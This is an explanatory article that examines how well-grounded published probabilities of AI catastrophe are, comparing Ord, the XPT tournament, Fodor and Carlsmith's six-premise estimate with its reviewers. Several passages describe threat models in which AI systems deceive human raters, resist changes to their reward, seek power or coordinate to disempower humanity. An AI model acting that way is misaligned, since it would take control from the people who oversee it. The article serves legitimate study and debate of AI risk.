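# Critiques of the evidence behind headline estimates of AI catastrophe

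## What the headline figures say and what such a figure can rest on

Since at least 2008, philosophers, forecasters and computer scientists have published estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. These estimates matter most to longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The best known estimate is from *The Precipice*, in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) put the chance that humanity loses its future this century at one in six. He considered AI the largest source of that risk, with a one in ten chance of causing the loss.

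Two years later the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Many of the participants were superforecasters, generalists with a documented record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions over short periods. The superforecasters' median probability for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, according to the summary Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI. Critics of the longtermist estimates cite this figure against them.

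Ord's 10% is about 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but the two estimates are for different events over different periods, so the ratio doesn't measure disagreement about one event.

### Three events with similar names

Ord's estimate is for existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, a worldwide collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and what Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can ever change. When the Los Angeles Review of Books asked him for an example without extinction, he described a disaster that brings down civilisation and damages the environment so badly that the loss is permanent. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers defining existential catastrophe simply as human extinction and finds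 at least two problems with that definition.

FRI asked about two other events. In the tournament, "extinction" meant that AI reduces the world population below 5,000. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that perhaps nothing in recorded history would qualify as a catastrophe, because even Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death, which each killed about 20% of the people then alive, did so over decades.

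| Term | What counts | Some figures for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | The destruction of humanity's long-term potential: extinction, collapse without recovery, or permanent dystopia | Ord: 10% by 2120 |
| Extinction (tournament) | No humans left, or fewer than 5,000 | XPT superforecasters: 0.38% by 2100; XPT AI experts: 3% by 2100 |
| Catastrophe (tournament) | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | XPT superforecasters: 2.13% by 2100; XPT AI experts: 12% by 2100 |

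Existential catastrophes include human extinction and some outcomes that people survive. If AI systems took permanent control of the world and left eight billion people alive but powerless, Ord could count that outcome, but neither of the tournament's definitions would cover it. A war that killed a billion people, after which the world rebuilt, would be a catastrophe in the tournament's sense but probably not an existential one. Writers often use these terms interchangeably. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, a data scientist's article for The Conversation, presents Ord's one in ten as the chance of extinction, though Ord was estimating the chance of existential catastrophe.

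The same forecasters give quite different estimates depending on the event they are asked about. The XPT superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the chance of it causing a catastrophe at 2.13%. The choice of event can also change which risk ranks higher. They thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%), but nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4% against 2.13%).

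The estimates also have different end dates. Ord's century runs to 2120, the tournament's longest-range questions end in 2100, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 5% estimate for existential catastrophe from AI ends in 2070. A longer period can only add risk, and how much it adds depends on when the forecaster expects dangerous AI to appear. For someone who expects it around 2090, nearly all the risk before 2120 falls after 2070.

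Some forecasts are conditional probabilities, meaning they assume that some other event happens. For example, some assume that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work, though each study defines it differently. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has an even chance of arriving this century, puts extinction at 10% if it does, and treats the danger from weaker AI as negligible. Her overall figure is then 0.5 × 10%, or 5%. Anyone who compares her 10% with a colleague's overall 5% will see a twofold disagreement, even though the two forecasters may agree completely.

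Neither Ord's 10% nor the superforecasters' 0.38% is conditional on AGI being developed. FRI asked participants conditional questions in a survey after the tournament, and Hadshar gives the results for those who replied. The 78 superforecasters among them had a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, their median was 1% for extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The AI experts' corresponding medians were 2%, 6% and 7%. The survey left "extinction" undefined, so even comparisons between these medians are a little loose.

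So a careful reader should discount some of the gap between 10% and 0.38%, though exactly how much can't be calculated from the published figures. But definitions can't explain all the disagreement in this field. In the tournament, AI experts and superforecasters answered the same extinction question with the same end date, and the experts' median was still about eight times as high.

### What a credence is

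The published estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are credences, which are people's degrees of belief in a claim, stated as probabilities. Nobody in this dispute claims to have measured the risk. One way to interpret a credence is as a betting price. Someone with a credence of 10% in an event should consider £1 a fair price for a ticket that pays £10 if the event happens. A winning ticket on human extinction would be worthless to its holder, so here the bet only explains what the number means.

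The more traditional view ties probability to frequency. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* explains that the chance of rolling a three with a fair die is one in six because threes come up in about a sixth of a long run of rolls. Weather forecasts fall in between repeatable and one-off events. Tomorrow happens only once, but a meteorologist makes thousands of forecasts, so anyone can check how often it rained on the days she gave a one in six chance of rain. She is well calibrated if it rained on about a sixth of them.

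No such count is possible for the end of humanity. The article therefore distinguishes calibration from discrimination, the ability to rank outcomes correctly by likelihood. Someone could be right that AI is a greater threat than asteroids and still be badly wrong about the size of both threats. *The Precipice* uses "probability" to mean the credence humanity ought to have given the best available evidence, which is a slightly stricter sense than personal belief. Under that definition, a critic can say that a number is mistaken and ask what evidence supports it.

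### Past cases, models and judgment

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish three ways a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic that a probability is sound. The forecaster can point to past cases, work from a model of how the event comes about, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment.

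Most everyday risk estimates use past cases. A car insurer estimates how likely a new customer is to crash from the accident records of similar drivers. These past events are the reference class. The insurer might start with drivers in the same city, then narrow the class by age or type of car. The estimate changes somewhat with the choice of class, perhaps by 20% in Narayanan and Kapoor's illustration, which an insurer can tolerate.

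Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research gave superforecasters their name, argued that there were still usable classes, such as failed negotiations, states withdrawing from international agreements, and forced currency conversions. Each would have led to a different starting figure.

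There are no past cases of AI catastrophe, only events that might be loosely comparable. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and those are the two things a forecaster most needs to know.

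A good model can support an estimate even when nobody has observed the event in question. Asteroids are the standard example. Nobody has seen an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity strike the Earth, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and impacts become rarer with size in a regular way. To estimate the probability of a global catastrophe, they can extend that pattern to impacts larger than any on record and separately estimate how much energy it would take to cause one. The Moon's surface also preserves a long record of impacts, which the French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti used in 2022 to calculate that the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century is about 1 in 300 million.

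Ord's figure for asteroids is 1 in a million, about 300 times higher, so estimates based on physics can still disagree. But someone who prefers one figure can say which assumption behind the other is wrong, perhaps the crater count or the threshold for catastrophe.

AI has no agreed model of this sort. The nearest attempts estimate how much computation AGI would require by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain performs, and then assuming a figure for the brain. Even if both assumptions were right, the result would help estimate when AGI might arrive, but not whether people could control it. Carlsmith instead breaks the path to catastrophe into steps and gives each a probability. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but someone still has to estimate the probabilities.

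The headline figures rest on judgment, and Ord comes close to conceding this. He writes that the existential risks are too complex for simple mathematical analysis and, because they are unprecedented, cannot be approximated by a long-run frequency. He gives numbers anyway, because a phrase such as "a grave risk of human extinction" might mean anything from 1% to 99% to different readers, and he adds that his estimates are imprecise and open to revision.

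The case for listening to superforecasters rests on their track record. That argument works well for elections and wars, where results come in within months, but existential risk is harder. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) reports that feedback on accuracy in this field is slow and that good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, acknowledges limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally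 well on them overall.

### Why longtermists want a number

Longtermists publish these hard-to-support probabilities because they want to compare causes, and a comparison needs some idea of how likely each disaster is. The stakes are the same whatever the cause of extinction. Greaves argues that the loss of humanity would plausibly mean a very large drop in expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability), partly because only humans have a realistic prospect of settling places beyond the Earth. With a loss that large, small changes in probability make a large difference to the result. A programme that cuts the risk from AI by a tenth removes one percentage point if the risk is 10%, but only 0.038 of a point if it is 0.38%, in which case a donor might do more good elsewhere. People choosing a career use the same comparison.

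Ord's estimates also underpin his belief that humanity has entered a short and uniquely dangerous period, which he calls the Precipice, and cannot survive many centuries of risk at the present level. At a constant risk of one in six per century, humanity would have about a 40% chance of lasting five centuries and about a 16% chance of lasting ten. At one in a hundred, his guess for the twentieth century, the chance of lasting ten would be about 90%. James Fodor, in his *Critical review of The Precipice*, separates this thesis from the weaker claim that the risks are higher than anyone should be comfortable with. He argues that engineered pandemics and unaligned AI are far less dangerous than Ord thinks, and that without them the case for a Precipice is unpersuasive.

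Even when a risk's probability is low, its priority also depends on how much others already spend on it and whether more effort would help. FRI asked the tournament's participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. FRI also asked them to divide $50 billion in an imagined world that spends nothing on catastrophic risk. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second.

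### Two different charges

Critics complain that the headline estimates are subjective. Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings dressed up as numbers" and conclude that neither past cases, nor models, nor judgment can support a probability of AI catastrophe that governments should act on.

The other complaint is about who supplies the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the AI safety community as rather insular and suspect that a high estimate has become a way to show commitment to the cause. They think AI researchers in general are a self-selected group, since people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to enter the field. They have the same suspicion about forecasters, many of whom have ties to effective altruism, a movement Ord helped start that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.

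Either complaint could be right without the other. The scientists who estimate asteroid risk are a small group with similar training, but this troubles few people because outsiders can check their crater data and calculations. A random sample of the world's population, on the other hand, might agree on 10% for AI catastrophe based only on a shared hunch. Surveying a wider range of people helps with a narrow pool, and the XPT partly did this by including superforecasters alongside the specialists. That could not make the numbers any less subjective, because the superforecasters' 0.38% is a judgment, just as Ord's 10% is.

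## Toby Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice*, Ord partly explains his judgment. He concedes that the evidence and arguments about AI are "far from watertight", and says he starts, very roughly, from the overall view of the expert community. He thinks experts see about a one in two chance that people will develop AI agents "capable of outperforming humans in almost every task" in the coming century. If that happens, he argues, it shouldn't be shocking if those agents inherit humanity's future, especially since getting them to act on human values (alignment) looks very hard.

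That passage gives only one probability, the 50% chance that the AI it describes arrives. The table of risks in the same chapter gives another, the 1 in 10 for "unaligned artificial intelligence". If weaker AI adds next to nothing to the danger, the chance of catastrophe given that the more capable AI arrives is 10% ÷ 50%, or 20%.

So Ord thinks that if people build such AI this century, humanity has about a one in five chance of losing its future to it. The book doesn't derive the 20%. Ord says his probabilities also draw on knowledge of each danger that he couldn't fit into a few pages. In a critical 2020 review, James Fodor finds this unsatisfactory in a book of over 400 pages.

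### The evidence for each half

To support the 50% figure, Ord cites a survey in which AI researchers on average gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2061. An endnote adds that researchers who were asked about occupations rather than tasks put the date at 2138. Fodor takes the gap as a sign that AI researchers have no special knowledge of the matter. He argues that they learn to build systems that solve well-defined problems and don't study technological trends or the limits of human ability. Their predecessors also expected far too much of the AI of the 1950s and 1960s and of the expert systems of the 1980s.

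These are good reasons to distrust the date but weaker reasons to think the risk is low, because an unreliable forecast can err in either direction, and Fodor himself puts this step at 50%.

Ord has since given a more definite view of the timing, telling the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He means systems that are capable of taking over the world and that make science and technology advance at least twice as fast. He stressed how uncertain he was and said he couldn't rule out such systems arriving within nine months.

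That date is hard to reconcile with the 2020 arithmetic. Someone with a median of 2038 must put the chance of arrival by 2120 well above 50%, unless she thinks that AI which hasn't arrived by 2038 probably won't arrive in the following eighty years. If she puts the chance at 90% and keeps the risk given arrival at 20%, her overall figure rises to 18%. To keep the overall figure at 10%, she would have to lower the risk given arrival to about 11%.

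Ord bases the 20% on arguments. He argues that humans control the planet because of their mental abilities, so they would give up control if they built something that surpassed those abilities, unless they had a very good plan for keeping control. In 2020 a leading approach to AGI combined deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for success. Ord argued that nobody could easily write human values into the reward. He also argued that a capable agent would resist attempts to change its reward, and would gather resources because they would help it earn more reward.

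Each of these steps is a reason to worry, but it's hard to see why they support 20% rather than 2% or 60%. Ord at least drew on a survey for the first half of his estimate, but the second half is his own judgment of how much weight the arguments deserve.

### How precise the figure is, and what it includes

Ord warns readers not to take his numbers as completely objective or as precise. He writes that they are meant to show the right order of magnitude, and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, which he puts at one in ten, that gives a range of about 3% to 30%.

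Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, finds even this range surprisingly narrow. He suggests that after a decade of research, a person might still be unsure how many zeros belong in such an estimate. One of his readers pointed out that the 3 may come from rounding to the nearest power of ten. A correctly rounded figure can be off by at most the square root of ten, or about 3.2, so "the right order of magnitude" and "within a factor of 3" amount to the same claim. This may explain the caveat, but it doesn't show that Ord's judgment is accurate enough to pick the right power of ten.

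Aird notes that the possible errors are also lopsided. The true risk could be a hundred times lower than Ord's 10%, but it can't be a hundred times higher.

It is also somewhat unclear what Ord was estimating. Aird lists several ways AI might destroy humanity's potential. A system might pursue its own ends against its operators' wishes, make a catastrophic mistake while trying to do what they want, faithfully serve a tyrant, or serve values that people believe they hold but would reject on reflection. Even a system with no goals could do the damage indirectly, for instance by destabilising relations between nuclear powers.

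Ord mostly discusses AI that seizes control, which he considers the most plausible route to catastrophe. He also mentions a slow slide into a future run by AI and deliberate misuse of powerful systems, but doesn't say whether his 10% estimate includes them. If it doesn't, his total for AI should be higher than 10%. He probably didn't leave them out for being too small, since his table includes a risk of one in a billion.

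### The least data and the largest number

Ord's table covers natural and human-made risks. Most of it appears below, with a rough description of the evidence available for each estimate.

| Risk | Ord's chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years | What a forecaster can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | Craters and telescope surveys |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | The history of disease |
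| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Near misses, known arsenals, climate models |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Temperature records and climate models |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Records of resource use and species loss |
| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology and dystopia | 1 in 50 | Mostly arguments |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Natural outbreaks, laboratory leaks, a few weapons programmes |
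| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | Nothing specific, by definition |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Arguments, surveys, the behaviour of weaker systems |

The last four rows, which cover the sources of risk that are hardest to study, combine to about 17.6%, roughly all of Ord's one in six. The other five add about 0.3%.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, calls this "regression to the inscrutable". In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert quote his complaint that effective altruists "place increasing confidence in the least evidentially and scientifically tractable risks". Thorstad told them that people had proposed that asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change or nuclear war could wipe out humanity, but that none looked likely to when examined. Effective altruists did some of that work themselves, but he says that instead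 of concluding that extinction is unlikely, they moved their concern to future biotechnology and AI, where there is little evidence to examine. He thinks that because the testable claims failed, we should be more doubtful about the others.

The hosts objected that if researchers can show that asteroids are a small risk but can't show the same for AI, it seems reasonable for most of the remaining worry to be about AI. Thorstad agreed, provided there is a substantial risk to distribute in the first place.

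Ruling out the familiar dangers makes AI look worse only to someone who already has good reason to think that the total risk is high. Suppose an author knows that one of the fifty sentences in her book is false. If she checks forty-nine and finds them true, she should conclude that the fiftieth is false. But if she didn't already know that the book contained an error, finding forty-nine true sentences should make her more confident in the last one. Thorstad doesn't think anyone has good reason to believe that the total risk is high. When pressed for his own estimate, he has suggested roughly a hundredth of Ord's.

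Ord reached one in ten by starting with the chance that advanced AI arrives and then judging how dangerous it would be. It therefore seems mistaken to say that he started with a total of one in six and gave AI whatever the other risks left over. He could have made his estimate without considering asteroids.

The pattern also has an innocent explanation. Our species has survived for roughly 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1% chance of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. Natural risk must therefore be far below 1% per century, and Ord uses this argument to justify his low figures for it. (Aird points out that it works less well for pandemics, since air travel and medicine have changed how disease spreads.) The survival record puts no such limit on the risk from technologies that didn't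 exist for most of that time. Because they are new, there is also little data about them, so even a careful forecaster's table might look like Ord's.

But the lack of an upper limit on the risk from AI isn't evidence for any particular estimate. The survival argument explains why the risk could be 10%, but it is equally compatible with a risk of one in 10,000.

Another reason for suspicion is a statistical effect called the optimiser's curse. When someone ranks several uncertain estimates, the top one is often there because it is a large overestimate. Suppose a forecaster puts one threat at 2% when its true probability is 0.25%, and another at 1.1% when its true probability is 1%. She ranks the first threat higher even though it is less likely. The least understood threats are the most likely to be ranked too high in this way, because people make the biggest errors when estimating them.

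A blogger simulated this in June 2026 with fifty well-understood threats and fifty speculative ones, and made the two groups equally dangerous. The estimates were typically off by a factor of ten for the first group and a hundred for the second. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, although the well-understood one was actually four times as dangerous. Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war.

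The simulation doesn't show that Ord has the order wrong. It assumes that very dangerous threats are rare, following the sort of distribution that describes earthquakes and the death tolls of terrorist attacks, and nobody can check whether that holds for causes of extinction. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* offers a common defence of Ord's table, suggesting that a reader can treat his values as a ranking, whatever she thinks of the individual numbers. The optimiser's curse weakens that defence because it can distort the ranking as well, even if the simulation's exact figures are wrong.

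### Fodor's one in two thousand

Fodor made his own estimate by dividing the path to catastrophe into four steps and arguing about each of them.

Fodor rates the development of AGI within a century "roughly as likely as not", and he doubts that the methods of 2020 would be enough to achieve it. Ord had cited programs that learned to play Atari games as a proof of concept for general agents. Fodor replies that such games, unlike the real world, offer few possible actions and a clear score.

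Fodor then asks whether AGI would gain the power to dominate humanity. He thinks Ord gives intelligence too much credit, because people are no cleverer than they were 10,000 years ago and became powerful by cooperating on a larger scale and building on what earlier generations learned. Ord cites Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan as individuals who acquired a large share of the world's power. Fodor answers that they mostly took over existing organisations by winning loyalty and inspiring fear, which he thinks a machine without a body would struggle to do.

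Fodor next questions whether AGI would have any reason to seize power. He says Ord's argument assumes an agent that maximises a reward, whereas humans often settle for what is good enough or follow habit. He also expects scientists to simulate a whole human brain before they build AGI by other means, and suggests that we could teach such a mind values roughly as we teach children.

Finally, AGI would have to wipe out humanity or keep control for good. Fodor thinks a superintelligent ruler might change its goals over time, so its rule might not leave humanity permanently worse off.

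He calls each of the last three steps "unlikely", which he takes to mean 10%. That gives 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's estimate. An AI safety researcher who replied to the review assigned different probabilities to the same steps.

| Step | Fodor | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| People develop AGI within a century | 50% | 80% |
| It gains the power to dominate humanity | 10% | 5% |
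| It has a reason to do so | 10% | 30% |
| It causes extinction or keeps control permanently | 10% | 99% |
| Overall | 0.05% | 1.2% |

The researcher then said that the steps described the wrong scenario. He expected many AI systems rather than a single dominant one, and thought that a large share of them might coordinate to take power. Merging the two middle steps to allow for this brought his total to about 8%, close to Ord's.

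Fodor and Ord both put the arrival of AGI at 50%, so their 200-fold disagreement is entirely about what happens afterwards. Fodor would get Ord's 20% for that stage if he gave each of his last three steps about 58%. Small changes to the individual steps have a large effect on the product. If Fodor had taken "unlikely" to mean 30%, his overall estimate would have been 1.35%.

His 10% for the final step looks particularly hard to defend. It covers extinction as well as permanent rule, and he concedes that his argument about changing goals is irrelevant if everyone is dead. The researcher saw little reason to hope that an AI hostile enough to subjugate people would later change its goals, and put the chance below 1%. The researcher also replied to the point about bodies, saying that in 2020 most people were conducting their social lives through a laptop screen.

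Brain simulation now looks unpromising too. Fodor relied on projections that it would be available by the second half of this century, but Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038.

Fodor's method lets readers see where they disagree with him, which they can't do with Ord's 20%. That makes his number easier to criticise, but it doesn't give him better evidence. He asks readers not to take his estimates very seriously, because he doesn't believe anyone has enough information to make sensible ones. By the same method he puts extinction from an engineered pandemic at two in a million, so even his estimates make AI the greater danger, by a factor of 250.

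### What Ord has said since

Events have given Fodor some support on whether AI would have a reason to seize power. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord says that the most advanced systems at the time of the book were game-playing agents trained to defeat an opponent. Language models, which are not inherently agents, have since replaced them at the frontier, so the threat scenario he had focused on in the book "doesn't directly apply". He calls this a big deal. Language models have also read an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong, and he now sees the problem as making them care about what they have read.

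He set other developments against this. He thought people could probably turn language models into powerful agents, which developers have since done on a large scale. The largest companies in the world had begun to race each other, which he considered bad for safety, while governments had started to take the danger seriously, which he considered good. When he was effectively asked for new numbers, he said that the old ones were heavily rounded and that none had "moved that far". He thought the risk from climate change had gone down, the risk from nuclear war had gone up, and the risk from AI had not clearly moved in either direction.

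In the same talk, Ord could point to the measurement that lowered his estimate of the existential risk from climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, and much of the risk had come from the possibility of extreme warming. With AI, he kept his estimate at one in ten even though the scenario behind much of his original argument no longer applied directly. The good and bad news may really have cancelled out, but without a model that connects the evidence to the number, an outsider can't tell whether that happened or the number was never very sensitive to the evidence.

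By his 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord was arguing for a moratorium on superintelligence. He thought AI systems improving their own successors probably wouldn't set off an explosion in capabilities, though he still considered one credible. He also said that being able to read the reasoning current models write before they answer was an extraordinary and unexpected advantage for safety.

### If the figure were one in a hundred

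In the book, Ord uses his estimates of each risk to suggest how the world should divide its efforts among them. When risks are equally easy to reduce, or when nobody knows which is easier, he recommends spending on each in proportion to its share of the total risk. AI would then receive three times as much as engineered pandemics and 100 times as much as nuclear war.

Four critics who spent seven weeks examining this chapter traced the rule to an earlier article, where it appears as a conjecture without proof. They also doubt that the risks are equally easy to reduce. Biologists understand pandemics fairly well, and much of the remaining work is engineering and policy, while AI researchers still disagree about how a catastrophe would unfold. The same money might therefore reduce risk more if spent on pandemics, even if AI is the larger threat. The critics would spend more on protections that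 help whatever causes a catastrophe, such as emergency supplies of food, water and medicine. They disagreed about whether unreliable probabilities are better than none.

Ord tells sceptics that they may not need to accept his exact number. He says that AI would still be a key global priority at an estimated risk of one in 100 instead of one in ten, and that it doesn't take much evidence to move a person from one estimate to the other.

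He is right about the evidence. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 100 would move to one in ten after learning a fact that is 11 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. But equally modest evidence pointing the other way would take Ord from one in ten down to one in 100. Fodor starts at one in 2,000, so he would need evidence with a ratio of about 222 to reach one in ten.

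## Joseph Carlsmith's six-step estimate and its reviewers

A year after *The Precipice*, Joseph Carlsmith, a research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to replace a broad judgment like Ord's with smaller ones that readers could dispute one at a time. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) assigns a probability to each of six premises and multiplies them to reach a risk of about 5% by 2070.

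Carlsmith considers only the danger that AI systems will pursue goals nobody intended, take power over people and keep it permanently. He leaves out people misusing AI, and any catastrophe in which the AI doesn't seek power. The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how power would help those plans.

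### Six premises and a product

| Step | Premise | Carlsmith's probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | By 2070, people can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build systems that won't seek unintended power in use than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
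| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's argument mostly concerns the middle four steps. His 65% for timelines comes from a forecast he doesn't defend in the report, and he admits he hasn't thought very much about the last step. On incentives, he expects planning and a good picture of the world to be useful for many jobs people want AI to do. His 20% doubt about this step comes mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised tools could do those jobs just as well.

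He explained the alignment step in a talk at Harvard in March 2022, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. One difficulty is that developers may have to train a system on a stand-in for what they want, such as human approval. A system rewarded for ratings of ten out of ten could learn to deceive the rater. A second difficulty is that a system can do well in training while acquiring a different goal from the one its trainers measured. For example, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans developed other goals and invented condoms.

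On the other hand, the system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, not in every conceivable one, and the developer can limit its abilities and monitor it. Carlsmith also expects ordinary testing to expose many problems unless the system hides them, and he settles on 40%.

Carlsmith expects smaller incidents to come first and give people a chance to respond, but he doubts that every developer would be careful enough. He thinks humanity might recover control even after a trillion dollars of damage, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He points out that several countries cut back on nuclear power after well-publicised accidents, and that people have largely refrained from human cloning.

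Carlsmith is unsure of his estimate. When he entered low and high figures for each step, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He had earlier put the low end at 0.1% in the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He also warns that the people he talks to most about AI are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

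In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no reasons and no new figures for the premises. He could have doubled his total by raising alignment difficulty alone from 40% to 80%, or by raising each of the first five figures by about 15% of its value. The six steps were meant to let readers distinguish between such different changes of mind, which they can't do without the new figures.

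### Twelve reviewers

Twelve invited reviewers, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, gave their own probabilities for the premises. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, merged the six steps into three. He gave a 95% probability to a version of the premise that alignment is difficult, and 95% to all the later steps combined.

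| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three steps together | – | – | Over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
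| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
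| Anonymous 2 | Over 99% | 50% | – | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | Below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both reach a total of 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubts that anyone will build the systems by 2070, but thinks that if people deploy badly aligned ones, serious damage is almost certain. The anonymous reviewer is confident that someone will build the systems, but expects early incidents to teach people enough to prevent serious damage.

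The reviewers differ most on alignment difficulty and disempowerment. If Carlsmith kept his other five figures and adopted Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment difficulty, his total would fall from 5% to about 0.013%. The first anonymous reviewer's 80% would instead raise it to about 10%. On disempowerment, Thorstad's 0.5% would make his total 0.06%, and Kokotajlo's 95% would make it 12%. Timelines matter less, because the reviewers' figures would put his total between about 0.8% and just under 8%.

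Low probabilities affect the total more than high ones in these swaps. A near-zero probability for any one step makes the total tiny whatever the other probabilities are, while a probability of 1 leaves the product of the others unchanged.

### From useful power to power-seeking

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, sets out the sort of doubt behind his 0.1%. Many arguments for AI risk rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will seek it. Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

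- Power would make many agents more likely to achieve their goals.
- Many agents will seek power.
- Many agents will seek it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

He says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on AI systems wanting power and caring about nothing else enough to hold them back.

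Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems will tend to seek power. Thorstad objects that several of these theorems concern keeping options open or avoiding shutdown, which is much less than taking over the world. Some also assume almost nothing about how designers choose a system's rewards, so they show at most that designers need to use some judgment. He adds that existing systems can reproduce a wide range of human moral judgments, and that nobody should assume without argument that more capable ones won't act on them.

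This is a gap in the case for the alignment step. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which covers closely related premises, treats the step as two separate claims: that some capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones, and that some of those systems will seek power.

But a gap in the argument for a claim isn't evidence that the claim has a one in a thousand chance of being true. Carlsmith's premises also require only some deployed AI systems to behave this way, so the risk could remain even if most never did.

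### Three averages of the same judgments

A single summary figure for the twelve reviewers' totals depends on the type of average. The median is 2.75%, the arithmetic mean is about 17%, and the geometric mean (the twelfth root of the totals' product) is about 1%. These figures treat "over 77%" as 77% and "below 0.001%" as 0.001%.

Soares's and Kokotajlo's estimates make up about 70% of the sum behind the arithmetic mean, which would be about 6% without them. The geometric mean is just as sensitive to low estimates, and would rise from 1% to about 2.7% without Thorstad's.

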